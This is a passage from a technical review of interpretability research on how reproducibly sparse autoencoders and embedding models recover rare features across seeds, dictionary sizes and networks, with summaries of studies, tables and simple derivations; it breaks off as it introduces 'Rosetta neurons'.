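A good fit also does not establish the square-root relationship. Bangachev and colleagues fitted only this curve, over a range in which 1/√f grows sixfold. If overlap fell in proportion to the logarithm of frequency instead, a straight line in 1/√f would still account for 94% of the variation at six evenly spaced values of 1/√f between 25 and 150. Distinguishing the two relationships would require data on much rarer words.

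Plain sampling error seems unlikely to matter much with training sets this large. The Llama 3.2 models in the experiment were trained on about 9 trillion tokens. A word with a frequency of 1 in 22,500 would occur about 400 million times in that much text, and σ/√n would be σ/20,000. Even the smallest training set among the text-embedding models, 60 billion tokens, would contain the word more than 2 million times. The effective count may be far lower, because occurrences in near-identical sentences add little new information. A network with limited capacity may also devote less of it to rarer words. Either effect could produce a similar trend, but the simple averaging argument would then no longer explain its exact shape.

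The windows might also contribute to the fall in agreement. The experiment looks for a word's neighbours only among the 500 words in its window. The 500 most common words include several other numbers besides "two", but a rarer word such as "walnut" may have no close relative in its window. Its ten nearest neighbours are then nearly tied with many other words, so small differences between models determine which ten are chosen. Overlap would fall even if the error per word stayed the same. Drawing every word's neighbours from the same fixed list would test this.

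Two models can also agree because both group words by frequency. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that word similarities partly reflect word frequency in all but one of the language models it tested. By the 0.1/r rule, frequencies differ by a factor of 500 within the first window but by a factor of only 1.25 between ranks 2,000 and 2,500, so this effect alone would make two such models agree more in the first window. Neither of the two controls rules this out.

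Still, independent evidence suggests that models learn rare words less well. On *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on words of different frequencies, scores fell sharply from frequent to rare words. This fits the idea that rare words are encoded noisily better than the idea that each network encodes them well but in its own way. Across 435 pairs of models, Bangachev and colleagues also found that agreement on image captions was higher when the model in the pair with less training text had been trained on a larger amount. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), language models agreed more on more predictable sentences, even after accounting for frequency, though the partial correlation was only 0.19. The sentences with the least agreement tended to contain rarer tokens, abbreviations and technical terms.

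It is unclear whether scale solves the problem. The largest models in the word experiment have 4 billion parameters, while Bangachev and colleagues say the largest current models have more than a trillion. More training data should reduce the noise. But within a model family, the link between frequency and agreement was typically stronger for the larger model. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to larger models having less bias, which leaves noise as a bigger part of the remaining disagreement.

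### Why more anchor pairs do not remove the noise

Suppose two networks share a true vector s for a word, up to a rotation Q, and each adds its own error. The first network's vector is s + e₁ and the second's is Qs + e₂. Even a researcher who knew Q exactly would be left with

Q(s + e₁) − (Qs + e₂) = Qe₁ − e₂.

If the errors are independent and average to zero, the expected squared length of this difference is the sum of the two errors' expected squared lengths. If that sum is 0.002 for a common word, it is 0.2 for a word 100 times rarer, because under the square-root law the rarer word's errors are 10 times as long. Anchor pairs help to estimate Q but don't change e₁ and e₂, which were fixed when the networks finished training.

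With more anchors, the translation error for a rare word should therefore fall at first and then level off above zero. Training the networks on more text that contains the word would reduce the remaining error, as would averaging the aligned vectors of several retrained copies. Bangachev and colleagues compared published models without retraining them, so they could not use such averages to separate noise from systematic differences between networks.

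## Rare features often fail to reappear when the same network is analysed twice

The word experiments compared the networks' own vectors. In many other comparisons, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each network to get a dictionary of features, then match the features in the two dictionaries. A concept can be missing from a dictionary even though both networks encode it.

Researchers measure how often this happens by training two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of one network, with the same data, and changing only the random starting values. Both dictionaries describe the same vectors, so a difference between networks can't explain why a feature appears in only one of them. If two dictionaries of one network share 40% of their features, then a 40% match between dictionaries of two networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

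### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made this comparison for several language models. Most of their autoencoders used TopK, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by decoder vectors (the feature directions) and once by encoder vectors, which determine when each feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

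Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. A first write-up by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, gave 53% for dictionaries of the same size on the same layer, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The feature pairs fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common.

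Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only a written description of this feature could predict where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples to show this contrast. Unshared features scored lower on average than shared ones, but a substantial number scored well.

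However, a good description of a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. Some of the readable features that appear in only one dictionary may therefore come from the method rather than the network.

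### Agreement by frequency

Song and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and a different layer from the one Paulo and Belrose used. Agreement between the dictionaries rose with each higher frequency band.

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
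| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The rare features here are rarer than rare topics in a text. A feature active on 0.13% of tokens, the frequency of Arabic script in the one-layer language model, would fall in the second most common band. A feature in the rarest band is active only 50 to 1,200 times in the whole training run, which leaves few examples from which to learn its direction. The large standard deviations in the two rarest bands show that some rare features match well and others hardly at all.

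Feature pairs with low similarity mostly represented different concepts. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each feature in a pair and rate how alike the two descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The average was 1.7 for the least similar pairs and 8.3 for the most similar. One exception was a pair of features that both responded to the word "yellow", which got a 9 although their directions were only loosely similar.

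Limited capacity is one possible reason for the trend, and Song and colleagues tested it on artificial data for which they knew the true features. The data had 800 features in ten groups of 80, and the dictionary had room for only 80. Group frequency fell as 1/rank. If pᵢ is the frequency of group i, the number of dictionary features that went to the group was roughly

Dᵢ = 80 · pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β, with β ≈ 1.4.

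A proportional split (β = 1) would give about 27 dictionary features to the most common group and 2.7 to the rarest. With β = 1.4, the most common group gets about 38 and the rarest 1.5. Since the rarest group contains 80 true features, each run can represent only one or two of them, and two runs will probably represent different ones. Song and colleagues also found that the dictionaries recovered the features of common groups more accurately.

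The true features in this test are the same in every run, so a dictionary that is too small is enough to make the recovered rare features differ between runs. A researcher could easily overlook this problem in a real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports another artificial test, in which the dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

Frequency only partly explains which features reappear. In the nine Pythia dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose, the rarest features were mostly unshared and the most common were mostly shared, but many unshared features were active more often than features found in all nine dictionaries. EleutherAI suspected absorption, in which specific features take over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover. If they take over different cases in each run, even a common concept can be divided differently.

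### Unstable features and the space they share

With only two or three dictionaries, it is hard to tell a feature that almost never recurs from one that was missed once by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated its reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average rate was about 75%. Roughly half of the features were stable, with a rate of at least 95%, and about a tenth were unstable, with a rate of at most 5%. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so stability reflects something the network learned.

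The share of unstable features depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained the older type, which penalises the total size of the activations. When it had a similar number of active features to TopK, only 0.3% of its features were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found the older type more reproducible, but Song and colleagues found the reverse, with an average similarity of 0.47 for the older type and 0.82 for TopK. Part of this disagreement probably arises because Song and colleagues' older-type dictionaries contained more features that were rarely or never active, which lower the average over the whole dictionary.

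Unstable features were active on 0.18% of token positions on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable features also tended to be narrower. Typical ones responded to words beginning with "Tor" or "Div", while typical stable features responded to reflexive pronouns or to "so as to" and similar phrases. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. Because the unstable features are both rare and fine-grained, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two properties.

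Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by removing them from the reconstructed vectors. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency. At the average rates, four unstable features account for about 1.6 times as many activations as one stable feature (4 × 0.18% against 0.44%). Removing the unstable features still did much less harm than removing the stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token, so rarity alone doesn't explain their small effect. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a rare feature could still be important in the few passages that depend on it.

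The individual unstable features differed from run to run, but they occupied much the same region. The main directions spanned by the unstable features of one dictionary approximated the space spanned by those of another well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on the next.

Suppose, for example, that a network represents eight compass headings, all equally common in the data, as evenly spaced directions in a plane. One dictionary learns features for north, east, south and west. It represents those headings with one active feature each and the headings in between with two, so north-east is north plus east, each at strength 0.71. A second dictionary learns north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. It represents north-east with one feature and north with two.

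Both dictionaries reconstruct every heading perfectly and use the same number of features on average, so training does not favour either one, and the random starting values determine which is learned. Both dictionaries span the same plane, but each feature of one has a similarity of only 0.71 with its best match in the other, which would just pass the usual threshold of 0.7. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can be arranged so that every axis of one set has a similarity of only 0.5 with its best match in the other, and then none would pass.

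Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. They generated vectors in 32 dimensions from 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. The 80 unconstrained features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time. They then subtracted the features that the dictionary had identified correctly and clustered what was left. This partly recovered the 20 true directions, so the vectors did contain that information.

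It is less clear how much of the instability in real models has this cause. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove it for every unstable feature. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of around 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. A randomly chosen 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of a random vector on average. Finding that two dictionaries place their unstable features in the same region therefore doesn't show that both can express a particular rare concept.

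However, the unstable directions seem to help with reconstruction. When the researchers briefly trained new dictionaries built from the features that recurred most often, some of those features drifted towards less reproducible directions.

### Crowding predicts recurrence better than frequency

If rarity were the main cause of instability, a feature's frequency should predict whether it recurs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on three TopK dictionaries of Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if both other dictionaries contained a match with a similarity of at least 0.7, and unstable if neither did. They excluded features matched in only one. They then used statistics from a single dictionary to try to predict which features were stable.

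The measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Frequency alone reached 0.610, while all six statistics together reached 0.869.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding by similar features | 0.816 | 0.032 |
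| Contribution to reconstruction when active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean strength when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Frequency was an even weaker predictor in other models, scoring 0.57 in Pythia-160M, 0.56 in Pythia-410M and 0.49 in GPT-2, which is no better than guessing. It did not improve the prediction once the other five statistics were known.

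This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result of Gerasimov and colleagues, whose stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. But they compared averages, which a few very common features can raise even when the typical stable and unstable features are about equally frequent, whereas AUROC depends only on the ranking. Lim and colleagues' logistic regression also assumes that the chance of recurring only rises or only falls with frequency, so it would miss part of an irregular pattern such as the one in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries.

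Lim and colleagues also left the rarest features out of their test, excluding any that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million). That cutoff would remove the two rarest bands in Song and colleagues' dictionary, where similarity was lowest. So frequency can still matter a great deal among the rarest features, even though it predicts little about those above the cutoff.

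Among those features, strength seems to matter more than frequency. A feature contributes variance p(1 − p)s², where p is how often it is active and s corresponds to its mean strength when active. Mean strength predicted recurrence far better than frequency did. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that very strong activations were more common among stable features.

The best single predictor of whether a feature recurs is crowding, the average cosine similarity between the feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a crowded region would seem to leave more freedom to rotate the directions.

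Lim and colleagues tested whether crowded features pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. They compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of the features, the correlation with the match was 0.95. They also rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its geometry but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted no better than chance.

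These checks show that the matches are real. They cover only features that matched, so they aren't evidence against the idea that the unmatched features share a subspace.

Crowding can help show whether features fail to recur because they are rare or because they represent fine distinctions. Features for closely related variants of one thing should have similar directions, and so should be crowded. If dictionaries failed to reproduce fine distinctions, crowded features should recur less often, but Lim and colleagues found that they recur more often. Crowding also predicted recurrence about equally well at all frequencies, so the result isn't a side effect of crowded features being common. However, similarity of direction is only a rough measure of similarity of meaning, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that narrow letter-pattern features were unstable, which suggests that fineness does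 matter. A clean test would compare how often features for similar and dissimilar categories recur at the same frequency and strength.

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run uses capacity to represent, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting values. This would fit the artificial test of Song and colleagues. Where a dictionary has many features for one kind of content, their directions lie close together, and each run has room for most of the concepts there.

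### Whether more training data helps

Agreement between seeds keeps improving with training long after the reconstruction stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small network that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to an average best-match similarity of 0.73. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in dictionaries with little training, the reconstruction can look finished while the features match barely better than random directions would. A low match rate may therefore mean only that the researchers stopped training early.

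At first, training on more data greatly increases the share of features that reappear. In the Pythia-70M dictionaries of Lim and colleagues, 15% of the features classed as either stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, and 76% after a billion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. By the same strict criterion that Paulo and Belrose used, 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. These runs may have begun from the same starting values as the reference, since two of the three matched pairs printed as examples have the same position in both dictionaries. If so, the percentages overstate how many features would match between independent runs.

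The match rate between seeds depends on the variety of the data as well as the amount of training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which uses a stricter threshold of 0.9, reports a rate of about 20% for dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on 200 million activation vectors. The rate was about 0.004% when training instead made many passes over a sample of only 12,288 vectors.

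But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, some features remained unstable. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. These figures cover whole dictionaries, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in rare features.

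A proof by Ghosh and colleagues offers one reason for the plateau. They showed that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grow, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that only one set of features, ignoring order, minimises the training loss. The compass example violates this condition because two dictionaries minimise the loss equally well, so more data would not decide between them. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* also attributes some alternative features that depend on the random seed to the training objective, because the features learned first change what remains for later ones to explain.

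Song and colleagues are more optimistic and cite a theorem under which TopK dictionaries must agree if reconstruction is perfect and the set of examples is suitable. The number of examples required is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary, which is about 10¹³³ for k = 20 and 16,384 features. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem guarantees nothing about rare features with realistic amounts of data.

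Changing the training method can raise agreement between runs without more data. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement from linking each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector. It also attributes the stability of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to shared starting values. A high agreement score is therefore meaningful only if the runs began independently.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to autoencoder training. Among features that remained in use, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features dropped out (from 16,384 to 1,699 in the main example), so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features in use. If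 the features that dropped out were mostly rare, the shared fraction rose partly because the autoencoders no longer represented the concepts that are hardest to match.

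## Whether larger dictionaries recover the rare features

A dictionary too small to hold all of a network's rare features keeps only some of them, and different training runs may keep different ones. The obvious remedy is a larger dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain assumptions larger dictionaries recover more of a network's true features, starting with the most frequent. If the assumptions hold, two networks with the same features could appear to share mainly the common ones when their dictionaries are too small.

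### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues model a representation in the usual way, as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. They assume that all the directions come from a fixed list of M "atomic" features, or atoms, that strengths are never negative, and that each input contains at most K atoms. For example, the atoms in a headline about Novak Djokovic winning Wimbledon might include tennis and Djokovic.

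The atoms must not overlap too much. Any combination of up to 2K atoms with strengths v must produce a vector at least γ times as long as v, for some fixed γ above zero. This ensures that two different sets of K atoms never add up to the same vector. The eight compass headings described earlier fail this requirement once K is 2, because north-east is also a sum of north and east.

If the inputs also include every combination of K atoms at enough different strengths, no other dictionary of the same size can represent every input exactly with K active features, and a smaller one would need at least 2K active features on some inputs.

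### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most frequent. The recovery principle is that a dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. An atom counts as recovered if some learned feature points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs.

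The theorem also assumes that the dictionary may use K active features per input and that its squared reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other, since no data could separate "salt" from "pepper" if they always occurred together. The strengths of the atoms in an input must also vary over a continuous range instead of rising and falling together.

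The proof starts with a dictionary that copies the m most common atoms. This dictionary makes errors only on inputs that contain a rarer atom, so its average squared error is at most K·T(m). The trained dictionary's error is at most a constant factor larger. If the atom "dog" is much more frequent than T(m), the trained dictionary must accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain "dog", or its average error would be too large.

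Now suppose K is 2. Inputs that combine "dog" and "grass" at varying strengths fill part of a plane. Different parts of the plane could use different pairs of learned features, but the limit on overlap forces nearby points to use nearly the same strengths. One pair must therefore cover a whole patch, so it must span nearly the same plane as the inputs. Another pair must do the same for "dog" and "sofa". These two planes meet only along the "dog" direction, so the two pairs share one learned feature, which points in that direction.

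Peng and colleagues had their proofs checked in the proof-checking language Lean, so the open question is how well the assumptions describe real networks.

### How much the bound guarantees

Suppose frequency falls as 1/rank². The frequencies beyond rank m then add up to about p₁/m, where p₁ is the frequency of the most common atom. Atom i has frequency p₁/i², so the condition becomes 1/i² ≥ C/m, or

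i ≤ √(m/C).

With C set to 1 for illustration, a dictionary of 16,384 features is guaranteed to recover about 128 atoms, and one of 131,072 features about 362. Making the dictionary eight times larger raises the guaranteed number only 2.8 times.

The actual constant constructed in the proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ when K is 32, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any dictionary that anyone could train. The guarantee also depends on the atoms' frequencies. If there were a million atoms and their frequencies fell as 1/rank, those beyond rank 131,072 would have a combined frequency about twice that of the most common atom. The theorem would then not guarantee recovery of any atom, even with C = 1. However, the bound is only a minimum, and atoms below it may still be recoverable.

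### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the embeddings of about 90 million texts from each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (Gemini) and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (Nemotron). The dictionary sizes doubled from 512 to 131,072. They counted a feature as persisting if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary of the same model.

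| Dictionary size | Atoms guaranteed (1/rank², C = 1) | Persistent Gemini features | Persistent Nemotron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 22 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 64 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 181 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

Far more features persist than even the generous version of the bound guarantees. But a smaller share persists at size 32,768 than at 4,096, even though the larger dictionary had to match only two others and the smaller one had to match five. The features that a larger dictionary adds thus seem less stable on average. Changing only the random seed gave a similar result for Gemini, with 87% of features matching at size 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. The number of matched features still rose fivefold, from 3,564 to 17,856.

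The persistence results partly depend on the number of active features the researchers allowed, which rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the 4,096-feature dictionaries as well, persistence fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

Many features also survive a change of training data. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Between each pair of collections, 26% to 59% of features matched, or about 4,300 to 9,700, compared with the 128 that the illustrative bound guarantees. Principal components matched at most 15% of the time, and usually about 1%.

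Matched features tended to be more frequent than unmatched ones. At the three largest sizes tested, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. For matches between training collections, the range was 84% to 93%, with each feature's frequency taken from the collection where it was rarer.

Frequency was a much weaker predictor for Lim and colleagues, who had excluded the rarest features. The results may also differ because Peng and colleagues counted a feature as present only when its activation exceeded the median of all positive activations in the dictionary, so their measure of frequency depends partly on how strongly the feature activates.

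To test broad and narrow concepts, Peng and colleagues looked for features that identify words by their first one or two letters, cities by continent or country, and organisms by their biological classification, from kingdom to genus. They chose the best feature for each category on half of the data and calculated its F1 score on the other half. F1 is high only if the feature finds most members of the category and seldom responds to anything else. At every level, average F1 was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features, so larger dictionaries did not lose broad features as they gained narrow ones.

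These categories are not very rare, though. Each needed at least 100 examples, and only 43 genera had enough species with common names to qualify. The test shows that large dictionaries can represent different levels of detail, but it doesn't cover the part of the tail where agreement between dictionaries was worst.

### Splitting and absorption

The hierarchy results were unexpected because broad features often seem to disappear as dictionaries grow. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a broad one. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "mathematics" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and others. In absorption, described earlier, the broad feature survives but has gaps, as when a feature for words that start with S fails to respond to "short".

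Peng and colleagues explain both through what they call molecules, which are learned features that mix several atoms. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular atoms, and that every picture of a cat contains "pet" and "cat" at strength 1, while every picture of a dog contains "pet" and "dog". The best dictionary depends on how many features it can spare for pets:

| Features available | Learned directions, before scaling to length 1 | Result |
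|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·pet + cat + dog | Active on all pets, but cannot tell cats from dogs |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | Exact, but no feature is active on all pets |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | Exact, with both the broad and the narrow features |

A broad feature can disappear as a dictionary grows and return when it grows further. Something like this happened in the Gemini dictionaries with words that begin with "a". At size 512, one feature responded to 96% of words in "ab-" and 88% of those in "ap-". At size 2,048, the corresponding feature responded to only 24% of "ab-" words and 34% of "ap-" words, and new features covered most of the rest. At size 131,072, the broad feature was back at 95% and 93%, alongside separate features for "ab-" and "ap-".

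But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active features at every dictionary size. So the main cause of splitting may be too few active features rather than too small a dictionary. The pet example shows why, since the two mixed features need only one activation per picture, while the three atoms need two. Jin and colleagues prove that a limit on the number of active features favours such mixtures, just as a penalty on total activation does.

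However, a mixed "pet + cat" feature is less accurate when the two concepts differ in strength. If a picture contains "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at 0.5, the mixed feature can at best represent each at 0.75, which leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained. A dictionary can fix this by keeping a separate "pet" feature alongside "pet + cat", but only if "cat" is never stronger than "pet", because otherwise "pet" would need a negative strength. *A is for Absorption* studied this kind of arrangement. The theorem of Peng and colleagues excludes it by assuming that the narrower concept, here "cat", is sometimes the stronger one. If that assumption fails in a real network, absorption could persist however large the dictionary becomes.

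The example also shows that the persistence test can wrongly count a feature as persistent when it was a mixture in the small dictionary and an atom in the large one. The mixture "pet + cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the atom "cat", just above the threshold of 0.7. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) makes a stricter comparison in a network trained on chemical molecules. It reports that in the early layers, over 80% of the features in a smaller dictionary had a match above 0.9 in a larger one. In other layers, 55–65% did. Much of the persistence may therefore be genuine, at least in that network.

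Other researchers doubt that there are indivisible features to find. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features of large dictionaries often decompose into combinations of features from smaller ones. Peng and colleagues instead decomposed the features of small dictionaries into those of their largest one. For example, a feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary that responded to "transform" mixed the film franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change, while the largest dictionary had a separate feature for each. That makes the largest dictionary easier to interpret, but rewriting one dictionary in terms of another doesn't establish which one the network uses.

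### Why size alone may not be enough

Artificial data offer a cleaner test, because the dictionary can be given room for all the true features. No feature then lies beyond rank m, so the theorem would guarantee complete recovery if its assumptions held. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran such a test with 3,200 true features and dictionaries of the same size. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, it recovered 43%, almost all from the frequent end of the range, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Since TopK succeeded with the same number of equally common features in the same number of dimensions, neither capacity nor crowding can explain its failure on the rare ones.

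Training may not reach the best dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (D., 2026) reports thousands of training runs on artificial nested features, none of which recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a true feature and its best match was only 0.5 to 0.7. The dictionaries also activated about ten times too many features, exceeding the theorem's limit of K. A hard limit such as TopK's would prevent that particular failure.

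Peng and colleagues had better results in simulations with 4,096 atoms, eight of them active at a time, and a billion training examples. When they set the atoms' weights to fall as 1/rank^1.6, about 95% of features persisted across dictionary sizes, judged by when the features were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) used a harder benchmark of 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies, and no design they tried recovered the features perfectly. Frequencies in that benchmark fall only as about 1/√rank, which is too slow for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

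Larger dictionaries could also use their extra features for common concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features that form a continuous shape, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. A dictionary can keep reducing its error slightly by covering the circle with more and narrower features. If frequency falls as 1/rank^(1+α) and the error on the circle falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of features assigned to it, then for β < α most new features eventually go to the common circle. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features recovered only 3 million distinct ones.

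Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real networks. Their dictionaries covered artificial shapes less finely when the vectors also varied in length, which may be more realistic. Peng and colleagues point out that twelve month-related features in Gemini are enough to reproduce the circle formed by the days of the year. A short list of features can therefore capture a curved shape, but covering the circle would also produce twelve features spaced around it.

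Very large dictionaries do represent rarer concepts, but they need more and more features to do so. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that rarer concepts generally needed a larger dictionary to get a feature. But 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 11 times as many active features as the smallest, despite being 32 times the size. Some of the inactive features could represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

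### Dictionaries for a special domain

Researchers can also make a rare concept more common by changing the training data. Suppose medical texts make up 1% of a collection, and a concept found only in those texts occurs in 1 of every 100,000 texts overall. In a collection of medical texts alone, it occurs in 1 of every 1,000. If frequencies fall as 1/rank² and C is 1, the dictionary size that guarantees recovery is p₁/pᵢ. That size is 100 times smaller for the medical collection if its most common atom is as frequent as the general collection's.

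*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes a method of this kind. Given a small set of examples from a domain of interest, such as toxic language, it takes a dictionary trained on general text and continues training it on text from that domain. Results on fish images in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggest why this could help. Dictionaries of a vision model found common body parts accurately without labels, but did substantially worse on rare ones. The paper recommends more data, targeted sampling or better training methods for such cases.

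To translate between two networks, both would need dictionaries trained on the same specialized domain. If far more of that domain's concepts then matched, the earlier failure would have come from the general dictionaries rather than from a difference between the networks.

### From one network to two

Peng and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Nemotron might share atoms, with each model assigning its own directions to a common list of features. Persistence within either model doesn't show this, and *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, lists sharing across models as a separate prediction. When Peng and colleagues compared the two models' largest dictionaries on the same texts, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features matched with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 with at least 0.5.

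The number of matches grew with dictionary size, but the matched share generally fell. This could mean that the models encode rare concepts differently, or that they share these concepts but each dictionary recovers a different subset of them, as happened in repeated runs on Gemini alone at size 32,768.

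## Which neurons and features different networks share

Peng and colleagues left open whether the unmatched features of Gemini and Nemotron came from the models or from the dictionaries trained on them. Comparing neurons avoids this ambiguity because neurons are part of the network, so finding them doesn't require training a dictionary. But comparing neurons can miss features that both networks spread over several neurons.

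### Rosetta neurons

Independently trained networks contain some neurons that respond to much the same inputs. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues studied such "universal" neurons in small GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) called them Rosetta neurons and counted them across model families and a wide range of sizes.

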